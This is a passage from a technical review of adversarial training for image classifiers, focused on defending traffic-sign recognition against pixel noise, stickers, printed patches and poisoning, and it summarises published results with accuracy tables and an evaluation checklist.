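The formula suggested that the previous leader's network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, with one real photograph for every seven generated images, and reached 73.71%. Another network was trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%, which is encouraging for small sign collections such as LISA,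 provided a generator can produce convincing signs.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that a larger network needs more data before it becomes more robust. With the standard 1.28 million training images, their large network had 55.0% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD and their huge network had 54.8%. With 13 million images, the huge network was 2.2 points ahead of the large one. Their best network trained on more than a billion web images and used about 15 times as much computation as the previous leader.

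Most of the training used shrunken images and one-step attacks to reduce computation. A short final stage used full-size images and three-step attacks. In a trial on a smaller network, this final stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that minor changes to the network's design, mainly to the layers that first process the image, also had a significant effect on robustness.

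### Why 100% may be out of reach

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

To estimate human accuracy, three members of the team then looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Some attacked horses, for example, no longer look like horses. Three researchers are a very small sample, but anyone can look at the images.

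On images of 32 × 32 pixels, a perturbation of ε = 8 is sometimes large enough to change the correct label. The same could happen with sign crops of that size, especially dim ones. A study that attacks signs at ε = 8 should show readers some of the attacked images.

### The cost in computation

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD adds a forward and a backward pass for each attack step, so each update takes eight of each instead of one.

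The real factor is somewhat lower because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, so the software can skip the parameter gradients. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes one unit of compute, and a backward pass takes one unit for the gradients that lead back to the pixels and another for the parameter gradients. An ordinary update takes 3 units, and an update with a 7-step attack takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, or 5.7 times as much. For the 10-step attack now usual on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues give a factor of nine. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 for robust training as a whole.

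The extra training time is easily manageable for sign classifiers. GTSRB has only about 39,000 training images, and if ordinary training takes an hour, training with 7-step PGD takes six to eight. The finished classifier runs as fast in the car as an ordinary one of the same size. Robust training does favour larger networks, which are harder to run on a car's computer, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using a network half the most efficient size adds only about 10% to the training computation if the network also sees more images.

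### The cost in clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network from 2017 scored 95.2% on clean photographs after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. To see how typical this is, Bunzel compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at ε = 4. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, it was 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons use a similar network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

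GTSRB has 43 classes, and some of its speed-limit signs differ by a single digit, so the poor result on CIFAR-100 may carry over to it. But traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, unlike the animals in CIFAR-100, so the problem may be less severe.

Clean accuracy matters on every journey, while robustness to attacks matters only when somebody attacks. Suppose the attack always defeats the ordinary network. The robust network from 2017 then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than

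7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8) ≈ 15%

of all images. Real attacks on signs are surely much rarer than that. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on attacked signs being unusually dangerous, as when someone picks the stop sign at a busy junction, or on a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Dimitris Tsipras, Mądry and others argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is inherent, and Bunzel cites their analysis as showing that poor training is not the only cause. Their argument concerns classifiers that combine many weak features. Suppose an image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that points to the right class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features that each lean towards the right class by 0.03 on average, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise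 to 0.01, a third of the lean, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. After the attack, the weak features of one class look exactly like the clean weak features of the other, so any classifier with 99% clean accuracy in this example has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

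The proof is sound, but it applies to an invented set of images. Real photographs may contain enough strong features for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and the recent gains suggest early networks were missing some of them. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 29 points, and the network that achieved it was also 6 points more accurate on clean images than its predecessor. More data and better training clearly reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

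The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network, and the gap on ImageNet is 12.2 points. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. Bunzel found two robust networks that were more accurate than their matched ordinary versions, but by no more than 0.4 points. It is still unknown whether enough data could close the gap. Engineers can measure it for a particular sign classifier by training the same network with and without adversarial training.

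### Choosing a balance with TRADES

The min-max problem uses only attacked images, so the trainer can't choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, adds a setting for this. They divided a network's errors under attack into images it misclassifies even without an attack and images it classifies correctly until an allowed change pushes them over the decision boundary. The 2017 network misclassifies 12.7% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack, and 20-step PGD causes errors on another 41.5%, for a total of 54.2%.

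TRADES has a term for each part:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max_(δ∈S) KL( p_θ(x) ‖ p_θ(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives to the image, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack can move them:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The second term is zero if the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged. It doesn't use the correct label, so it rewards the network for giving steady answers, while the first term rewards correct ones.

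Suppose a two-class network gives a clean stop sign a probability of 0.97 for "stop", and the worst change to the image lowers this to 0.60. The clean loss is 0.03 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.39. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total is 0.03 + 5 × 0.39, or about 2, nearly all of it from the second term. Training will therefore mainly make the prediction more stable, even though it is already correct. With β = 0, the method becomes ordinary training. A larger β usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports the same trade-off when the corresponding setting of a related method is varied on two sizes of network.

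The random start of the standard loop becomes essential here, because the divergence has its minimum of zero at the clean image, where its gradient is therefore also zero.

TRADES became a common baseline, but a different loss beat it on CIFAR-100 in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025). With the same network and no extra data, robust accuracy was 1.12 percentage points higher and clean accuracy was 2.54 points higher.

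### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can make a network less robust. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked new images peaks and then declines. This is called robust overfitting, and it happens even with multi-step PGD. It differs from the sudden collapse that Pan tracked in one-step training.

The simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the version that did best. Many researchers also average the network's parameters over many updates. This helps, although late in training the averaged versions have themselves overfitted. Training on more images also helps. In their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the networks nearly every generated image only once, so the networks had little chance to memorise any.

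GTSRB has 30 similar pictures of each physical sign. If researchers choose the held-out images at random, pictures of the same sign end up in both the training set and the held-out set. Held-out accuracy can then keep rising while accuracy on unfamiliar signs is already falling.

### How a weak attack flatters a defence

PGD follows the gradient, so it can miss a harmful change when the gradient is zero or misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking.

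Multiplying the three-pixel classifier's original weights, (1, −2, 0.5), by 1,000 is enough to make it appear robust to FGSM. Every score becomes 1,000 times larger but keeps its sign, so the classifier gives the same answers and is just as easy to fool. The clean stop sign now scores 300 instead of 0.3, and the gradient of its loss is roughly 10⁻¹²⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient to change each pixel, so a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. The defence therefore appears to succeed, even though the altered image (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) still scores −50, which means "give way".

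Defences that round pixel values or add random noise can mask gradients too. Trying a black-box attack is one way to detect this. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does more damage, the white-box test is flawed. The 2017 results on CIFAR-10 pass this check, with 45.8% accuracy against an attacker with full access and 64.2% against changes computed on a copy. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that makes this comparison automatically before it runs the main attacks.

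AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a network is less likely to pass just because one attack is weak. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, while the other targets particular wrong classes and uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 1,000. The third attack searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes in square regions and needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

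The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack varies considerably. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one percentage point for networks like theirs, using 40-step PGD. But in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a one-step method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, since designers may tune a defence until it passes. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, based on how that defence works. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can follow the average gradient over many draws of the noise. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports its defence's robust accuracy under an attack of this kind because that attack lowered accuracy the most. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks because they can find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses,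 and it particularly wants them for networks whose AutoAttack scores look too high.

### A checklist for studies of signs

1. **What could the attacker change?** A robust accuracy is meaningless without the perturbation set and ε, and the image size helps a reader judge whether the attacked signs are still legible.
2. **How strong was the attack?** Look for AutoAttack, or for PGD with many steps and several restarts. A good score against FGSM alone is very weak evidence.
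3. **Did a black-box attack do more damage than the white-box one?** If so, suspect gradient masking.
4. **Does accuracy collapse when ε is very large?** At ε = 128 an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so no classifier can score higher than the share of the commonest class. A higher score means that the attack is broken.
5. **How accurate is the same network after ordinary training?** Without that figure, readers can't tell what the defence cost on clean signs.
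6. **Which images did the researchers use to choose the final version?** They should be separate from the test images and show different physical signs from the training set.
7. **Did the attack cover the whole system?** If the defence includes a filter or a detector of suspicious images, the attacker should have had access to that as well.

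## Does it protect sign classifiers from small changes spread over the whole sign?

Adversarial training mostly protects sign classifiers from these changes, as long as they are no larger than those used in training. Two research groups found that after a PGD attack at ε = 8, ordinary sign classifiers identified only 20 to 25% of signs correctly, while adversarially trained ones identified about 87%. Few attackers could make such changes on the road, because they would have to tamper with the camera's output or cover the sign with a very accurately printed poster. But adversarial training was designed for this kind of change, so the results show how well it can protect sign classifiers when the training matches the attack.

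### Raising ε in stages

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) report an early test on American signs in an appendix to *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, a study of stickers. They used the 16 LISA classes with the best pictures, with 3,509 images for training and 1,148 for validation. Their network was the small design from Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. After ordinary training, it labelled 98.69% of the validation images correctly.

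Training with seven-step PGD worked at ε = 4 and ε = 8 but made no progress at ε = 16. A likely reason is that an attacker with a large ε can cancel the little a new network has learned about signs. The network may then end up giving every image the same label, as the smallest MNIST network did.

Wu and colleagues overcame this with curriculum adversarial training, which Qi-Zhi Cai, Chang Liu and Dawn Song had proposed in 2018. Training starts with a small ε and continues until the network resists changes of that size, then resumes from the same parameters with a larger ε. Wu and colleagues used ε values of 4, 8, 16 and 32. When the attacker is first allowed to change pixel values by up to 16, the network can already classify most signs correctly after changes of up to 8, so many of the attacked images are only slightly too hard for it and it can still learn from them.

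The table gives the accuracy of each network after 20-step PGD on all the validation images.

| Training | Clean | Attack at ε = 4 | Attack at ε = 8 | Attack at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 61.58% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| Up to ε = 4 | 99.13% | 91.90% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| Up to ε = 8 | 98.72% | 93.64% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| Up to ε = 16 | 96.95% | 92.51% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| Up to ε = 32 | 65.63% | 50.78% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

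Training up to ε = 8 did not reduce clean accuracy. Training up to ε = 16 lowered it by 1.74 percentage points, but the network then did 10.5 points better against attacks at ε = 8 than the one trained only up to 8. An engineer who expects attacks of a certain size should therefore consider training on somewhat larger ones.

The network trained up to 16 makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one if attackers alter more than

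1.74 / (1.74 + 62.11) ≈ 2.7%

of the signs it sees. For the CIFAR-10 network from 2017, the same calculation gave about 15%.

Training failed at ε = 32. The resulting network classified only 65.63% of clean signs correctly, and it misclassified more than 90% of the 40 clean stop signs set aside for the sticker tests. Resisting changes this large may be impossible, because they could make some of LISA's dim or greyscale pictures of different signs identical. The network was also very small, and a larger one might have done better.

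The result at ε = 8 looks fairly solid. When Wu and colleagues increased the attack from seven steps to 20, the accuracy of the network trained on perturbations up to ε = 16 fell only from 87.63% to 86.76%. At ε = 16 it fell from 64.02% to 54.01%, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. They could not test the network with AutoAttack, which did not exist yet. They also dropped the blurriest pictures and rarest signs, which a car would still have to read. If the training and validation sets shared physical signs, as can happen with video frames, all the scores are too high.

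Wu and colleagues tested one other defence, randomised smoothing, on the same signs. It makes many copies of an image (1,000 here), adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. The attacks were limited by the ℓ2 length of the change. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a length of 1 is about 4.6 out of 255 per value if the change is spread evenly. At that length, the ordinary network scored 25.78%. Smoothing with a moderate amount of noise raised this to 76.13% and lowered clean accuracy to 96.28%. At a length of 2, the smoothed network scored only 35.31%.

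These tests were run because adversarial training had done badly against stickers. Even the best adversarially trained network classified fewer than half the stop signs correctly under a strong sticker attack. The same network did well against pixel noise, so the training had evidently worked, but it failed against stickers because they are a different kind of change.

### One-step training on German signs

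Sitawarin and colleagues tried adversarial training on GTSRB in 2018, with a network of three convolutional and two fully connected layers. They gave clean and altered images equal weight in the loss:

0.5 · L(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · L(θ, x′, y)

where x′ is the image after one FGSM step with ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 77 out of 255. They chose this value because most of their own attacks changed no pixel value by more than that. Accuracy on clean validation images was 96.37%, compared with 98.50% for the undefended network.

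The attack used in testing was much more thorough than the one used in training. It ran an optimiser for up to 3,000 steps to search for a change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, on average, to many randomly tilted, brightened and resized copies of the sign. A penalty kept the change small. Each attack took about 60 seconds to compute, far too long to repeat for every training image, so the team trained on FGSM images instead.

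The test used 22 high-resolution pictures of signs, with 20 target labels for each. The attack succeeded 54.34% of the time on the undefended network and 2.53% on the defended one. When the researchers randomly tilted, brightened and resized the attacked images, the success rates were 36.65% and 2.47%, respectively.

The defence did much worse on GTSRB's own test images. Sitawarin and colleagues report in an appendix that the attack succeeded on 99.07% of these images without the defence and 36.35% with it. Part of the difference between the test images and the high-resolution pictures comes from resizing. For the high-resolution pictures, the software designed the change at 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged it to fit the photograph, and then shrank the altered photograph for the classifier. This resizing blurred the pattern, whereas the change to the test images reached the classifier intact. A printed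 sign is also photographed and resized before classification, so the 2.53% may be closer to what an attacker with a printer could achieve, but 36.35% is the better measure of the network's own robustness.

The very large ε is another reason for caution, because no classifier could resist every change of up to 77 and still read 96% of clean signs. The network probably learned to cope with FGSM's pattern, perhaps partly through label leaking, and gained some real robustness that helped against the optimiser. The team also tuned the attack's settings on the undefended network. An attacker who tuned them on the defended one might do better.

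Sitawarin and colleagues also tried Mądry and colleagues' multi-step training, which should have avoided the weaknesses of FGSM. On their enlarged training set of 86,000 images it failed to converge, which they blamed on the network's small capacity. When trained on the original images, the network reached 96.2% accuracy but resisted their attacks less well than the FGSM-trained network. If they used ε = 0.3 here too, the failure to converge is unsurprising, since Wu and colleagues' training broke down at an ε less than half as large, even when they raised it in stages.

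The team tested the defended network only digitally. They also printed altered signs and drove past them with a camera, but only to attack undefended networks.

### Logos and lenticular prints

The team also tried to make the network classify images of other things as signs. They altered seven well-known logos, with 20 target labels each, and the undefended network gave the target label in 120 of the 140 cases (85.71%). After adversarial training, it did so in 16 cases (11.42%). In a third version of the attack, they drew shapes such as a heart or the words "Hello, World!" on blank coloured discs and used the optimiser to set the colours inside the shapes. Adversarial training reduced this version's success rate from 29.44% to 6.67%.

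Adversarial training gives less protection here because all the attacked images in training are altered pictures of road signs. A coffee-shop logo is far from any of them, so the min-max problem doesn't constrain how the network labels it.

The network also has no correct label for an image that isn't a sign, because it must divide its probability among 43 classes that are all signs. This normally does little harm, because a logo produces a low confidence or a label that changes from frame to frame, and the software discards it. The altered logos passed this check on the undefended network, with an average confidence of 0.975 in the chosen label. On the defended network, the successful logos averaged 0.81, so a strict threshold would have removed some of them. The successful coloured discs averaged 0.996 and would mostly have passed.

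Even so, the training stopped about 87% of the logo attacks that had worked before, compared with 95% of the attacks on real signs, so some of the robustness carries over to pictures outside the training set. Adding a "not a sign" class of logos and advertisements, and attacking those images during training as well, could improve this further. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try this.

Lenticular prints, the ridged plastic pictures that change as the viewer moves, are a harder problem. The attacker cuts two images into thin strips, interleaves them and puts a sheet of narrow lenses on top, so that each image is visible only from certain angles. Sitawarin and colleagues made one that showed "no passing" from one height and "speed limit 60" from another. They photographed three such prints from 1.9 metres away, at camera heights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 metres, and the classifier identified whichever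 sign was visible from each height with a confidence of 1.0.

The camera receives a clean picture of a real sign and the network labels it correctly, but the driver sees a different sign. Adversarial training has no error to correct, because the camera's image is the same as a normal photograph of the sign it shows. A network that rejected the print would also reject the genuine sign. A map of speed limits, or a second camera at another height, would be more useful.

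The attack works only at certain viewing angles. With the lenses the team used, the driver's line of sight and the camera's had to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. If the sign is level with the driver's eyes and the camera is a metre lower, the car has to be within about 4.5 metres of the sign for the angles to differ enough. A camera behind the windscreen, close to eye level, would have to be even closer to the sign. Lenses with a narrower viewing angle would work from further away, but the team tested only one kind.

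### What newer studies have tested

Many recent papers on attacks against sign classifiers recommend adversarial training, but fewer test it. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, trained a compact network on all 47 LISA classes and left defences, including adversarial training, to future work. The network classified 84.93% of clean signs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 17.26% under FGSM with ε = 0.1 and to 12.40% under 10-step PGD with ε = 0.05. They rescaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so an ε of 0.05 equals about 6 on the 0–255 pixel scale if they applied the attack after rescaling, and about 13 if they applied it before.

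Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, attacked three ordinary networks trained on GTSRB. They mention adversarial training only as background, and their defence is a vote among the three networks. With ε = 0.03, or about 8 out of 255, 10-step PGD reduced the networks' accuracy to between 46.90% and 56.77%. FGSM at the same ε reduced it by about one percentage point.

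Those scores are surprisingly high for undefended networks, and the attack may have been weak. Gao and colleagues also tested the networks on a set of Arabic signs, where one network's accuracy rose from 92.14% to 92.21% when ε increased from 0.03 to 0.05. The larger ε allows every change that the smaller one does, so a thorough attack would leave accuracy no higher at 0.05 than at 0.03.

The choice of network also affects the results. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) compared the small networks that most sign studies use with general-purpose designs and found the small ones easiest to attack. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both the faint and the visible attacks, but ResNet18 and EfficientNet did not. Wu and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues both used small networks, so they may have exaggerated how vulnerable an ordinary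 sign classifier is, and therefore how much adversarial training helps.

Three other studies did train on attacked or altered sign images, but each addressed a different question. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) built a classifier that first recognises attributes such as colour and shape, then identifies the sign from their combination. They used PGD with ε up to 0.11, or about 28 out of 255, to attack one attribute at a time on a subset of GTSRB. Attacking one attribute also disrupted recognition of the others, because the network had learned that they go together. For example, every diamond in this subset is white, so the network could use the shape as evidence of the colour.

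When Chen and Zhao added attacked images to the training data, the damage spread less between attributes, and accuracy under attack improved at every perturbation size (ε) they tried. However, they selected signs that differ in at least three attributes. This leaves out the hardest cases, such as telling a 30 sign from an 80 sign, which have the same shape and colours.

Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested adversarial training against poisoned training data. The attack adds faint noise to the training images that makes each class very easy to recognise, so the network learns the noise instead of the signs and then fails on clean pictures from the road. With noise of up to 16 out of 255 in every GTSRB training image, accuracy on clean signs fell from 99.90% to 10.6%. Adversarial training raised it to 91.52%, and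 simple changes to the images, such as converting them to greyscale, raised it to 96.05%. With noise of up to 8 out of 255, accuracy was 22.38% after poisoning, 98.87% with adversarial training and 99.59% with the image changes.

This is a useful side benefit, but the final test used only clean signs, so it didn't measure protection against attacks on a finished classifier. The poisoning threat is also narrow, because accuracy stayed above 90% without any defence when the team left just 5% of the training images unpoisoned.

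*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) limited how many pixels could change but not by how much. For GTSRB, the networks were trained on changes to as many as 72 of the 1,024 pixels and tested on changes to 12. These isolated dots resemble tiny stickers more than noise over the whole sign. On CIFAR-100, with a test limit of 10 pixels, the paper's smoothed loss raised the robust accuracy of one multi-step method from 50.2% to 55.3%.

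*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026), the newest comparison of defences for signs, tested ten methods on GTSRB and LISA. It allowed only clean images in training, which ruled out adversarial training. Its attacks were shadows, light and printed patches, with no pixel noise. None of these newer studies gives an AutoAttack score for a sign classifier trained against noise over the whole image, so the best evidence on that question is still several years old.

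### Are signs easier to defend than the objects in CIFAR-10?

The most direct comparison comes from M. Singh and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* is about making explanations of a network's decisions more stable but includes standard adversarial training as a baseline. They trained the same large network design on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and a smaller one on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. They used 7 steps of PGD in training (10 for CIFAR-10) and 40 in testing, all at ε = 8.

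| Images | Classes | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 99.43% | 19.9% | 98.36% | 87.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.26% | 0% | 87.32% | 44.07% |
| SVHN | 10 | 95.66% | 0% | 92.84% | 50.12% |

Sign classifiers were far easier to defend than CIFAR-10 classifiers. Adversarial training cut clean accuracy by about one point on GTSRB and eight on CIFAR-10, and under attack the trained sign classifier was nearly twice as accurate as the trained CIFAR-10 one. Its accuracy under attack agrees well with the 86.76% that Wu and colleagues measured on American signs with a much smaller network. Without adversarial training, the attack defeated the sign classifier on four signs out of five and the CIFAR-10 classifier on every image. Because that sign classifier was a large network, this partly answers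 the worry about small networks.

The number of classes can't be the reason. GTSRB has more than four times as many as CIFAR-10, and SVHN has the same number as CIFAR-10 but did only slightly better.

Fixed designs are a better explanation. Every German stop sign follows the same template, so photographs of it differ mainly in light, angle, sharpness and wear, while two photographs of a bird may have almost nothing in common. Hapuarachchi and colleagues similarly argue that sign classifiers are harder to poison because images within a class vary so little that networks learn them easily. The fixed designs would also explain why the sign classifier became much more robust even though GTSRB has only about 900 training images per class on average, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Extra images were a large part of the progress on CIFAR-10, and the low variety among signs may give much of the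 same benefit without extra images.

Signs also have several strong features that indicate the same class. A stop sign, for example, is red, has a word across the middle, and is the only octagonal sign. A change of 8 out of 255 hardly affects these features in a well-lit picture, so a network can do without the faint patterns that an attacker could reverse. In the terms of Tsipras and colleagues' example, a sign's strong features are right nearly all the time, so a network loses little accuracy by relying on them alone.

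Neither explanation accounts for all the results. House numbers are also printed symbols, but they vary in typeface and often have other digits beside them, and the network trained on them was smaller. The network trained on flower photographs, which follow no template, kept 69.85% in the same tests. Image size and the amount of background probably matter too, but M. Singh and colleagues did not set out to separate these causes.

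The 87.49% average may also hide large differences between signs. The features that protect a stop sign don't help distinguish a 30 speed limit from an 80, since those signs differ by only a few pixels in one digit. Robust accuracy for each class would show how large the differences are, and it would matter more to a carmaker than the average. The 87.49% came from the original 2017 method with no extra images, so the newer methods that improved results on CIFAR-10 might raise it too.

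## Does it protect sign classifiers from stickers?

Training against pixel noise gives a sign classifier limited protection from stickers. Training against simulated stickers works much better, at least when the test stickers resemble the training ones. In the best-known comparison, Wu and colleagues put simulated stickers on pictures of 40 stop signs. An ordinary classifier labelled 25% of them correctly, the best classifier trained on pixel noise labelled 42.5%, and one trained on pictures with a small adversarial rectangle labelled 90.5%. In later tests with stronger attacks, accuracy ranged from about 90% on German signs to 45% for a compact network tested with four stickers at once.

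### Why a pixel limit misses stickers

A 32 × 32 colour picture of a stop sign has 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. A 7 × 7 sticker covers 49 of the 1,024 pixels (4.8%) and changes 147 values. In this example, it changes each by 0.5, the difference between mid-grey and white. The table compares the sticker with noise at the usual limit of 8/255.

| | Noise over the whole picture | 7 × 7 sticker |
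|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 3,072 | 147 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 length | 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 | 0.5 × √147 ≈ 6.06 |
| Sum of all the changes | 96.4 | 73.5 |

The sticker changes pixels by 16 times the limit. Its ℓ2 norm is 3.5 times that of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full limit, even though the sticker changes the picture less in total.

A linear classifier shows how this affects training. Noise can lower its score by at most ε‖w‖₁, which depends only on the total size of the weights. The sticker can lower it by at most

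0.5 × max_W Σ_(i∈W) |wᵢ|

where W is any 7 × 7 window, so what matters is how much weight lies in one place. If all 3,072 weights have size 0.01, the noise lowers the score by 0.96 and the sticker by 0.74. Now suppose another classifier has the same total weight but puts all of it in one window, say over the digits of a speed limit. The noise still lowers the score by 0.96, but a sticker over the digits lowers it by 15.4. Training against noise gives no reason to prefer the first classifier to the second. Real networks are not linear, but they too can rely heavily on one small part of a sign.

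### The stop-sign test

Wu and colleagues used the small LISA network and the 16 sign classes from their noise experiments. They copied the positions of the small rectangular stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign. The attack kept these positions fixed, started with random colours, and adjusted the colours for up to 1,000 steps to raise the classifier's loss. It succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had aimed for a particular one.

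| Defence | All signs, clean | Stop signs, clean | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69% | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| PGD training, up to ε = 16 | 96.95% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.51% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangle training, fast search | 95.82% | 100% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |

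The PGD row is the best of several versions. Most of the others did at best slightly better than the undefended network.

Randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, did better here than PGD training. The best setting used noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, which typically moved each colour value by about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. Noise that strong is enough to obscure a fine pattern of colours inside a sticker, which may be why the method helped.

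The sticker is too large for smoothing's mathematical guarantee to explain the result. If the network gives the most common label to a share p of the noisy copies, no change with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter that label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a limit of about 0.62. The 7 × 7 sticker has a length of 6.06, so any protection against it is a side effect. Wu and colleagues didn't find this protection when they drew adversarial spectacle frames on pictures of faces, where smoothing left accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

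### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues kept the min-max problem and replaced the perturbation set. Their attacker may put one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and colour it freely:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(m,c) L(θ, (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ c, y) ]

Here m is a mask that equals 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it, c holds the attacker's colours, and ⊙ means multiplication value by value. The network therefore receives the original picture outside the rectangle and the attacker's colours inside it. For signs, the rectangle measured 7 × 7 or 10 × 5 pixels, about 5% of the picture.

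The hard part is finding the worst rectangle. With positions two pixels apart, there are up to 256 places to try, and a separate 30-step PGD search at each would make a training update roughly 5,000 times as expensive as an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues split the search in two:

1. Put a plain grey rectangle at each position in turn and record the loss.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
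3. Run PGD on the colours inside the rectangle, letting each value move by up to 127.5. From mid-grey, that is enough to reach any colour.
4. Update the network's parameters on the altered picture and its true label.

This takes about 100 times as much computation as an ordinary update, by the rule of thumb used earlier for PGD training. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss on the clean picture, sums its squares inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the largest sums. This reduces the factor to about 25. Training lasted only five epochs, so even the slow version is practical for a dataset as small as LISA.

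*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) had already added patches to the training images of ImageNet classifiers, but each patch had to work on many images. Wu and colleagues computed a new rectangle for every image, as Mądry and colleagues had done with noise.

Rectangle training reduced accuracy on clean signs by 6.2 percentage points with the full search and 2.9 with the fast one, compared with 1.7 for PGD training up to ε = 16. A likely reason is that the worst position for a rectangle is often over the symbol or digits. With those hidden, a picture may no longer have a single correct answer, so training on it teaches the network to choose a label without enough evidence.

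### What 40 signs can establish

A sample of 40 leaves a wide margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it. For a share p of n signs, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

| Defence | Correct signs out of 40 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14% to 40% |
| PGD training | 17 | 29% to 58% |
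| Randomised smoothing | 25 | 47% to 76% |
| Rectangle training, fast search | about 34 | 71% to 93% |
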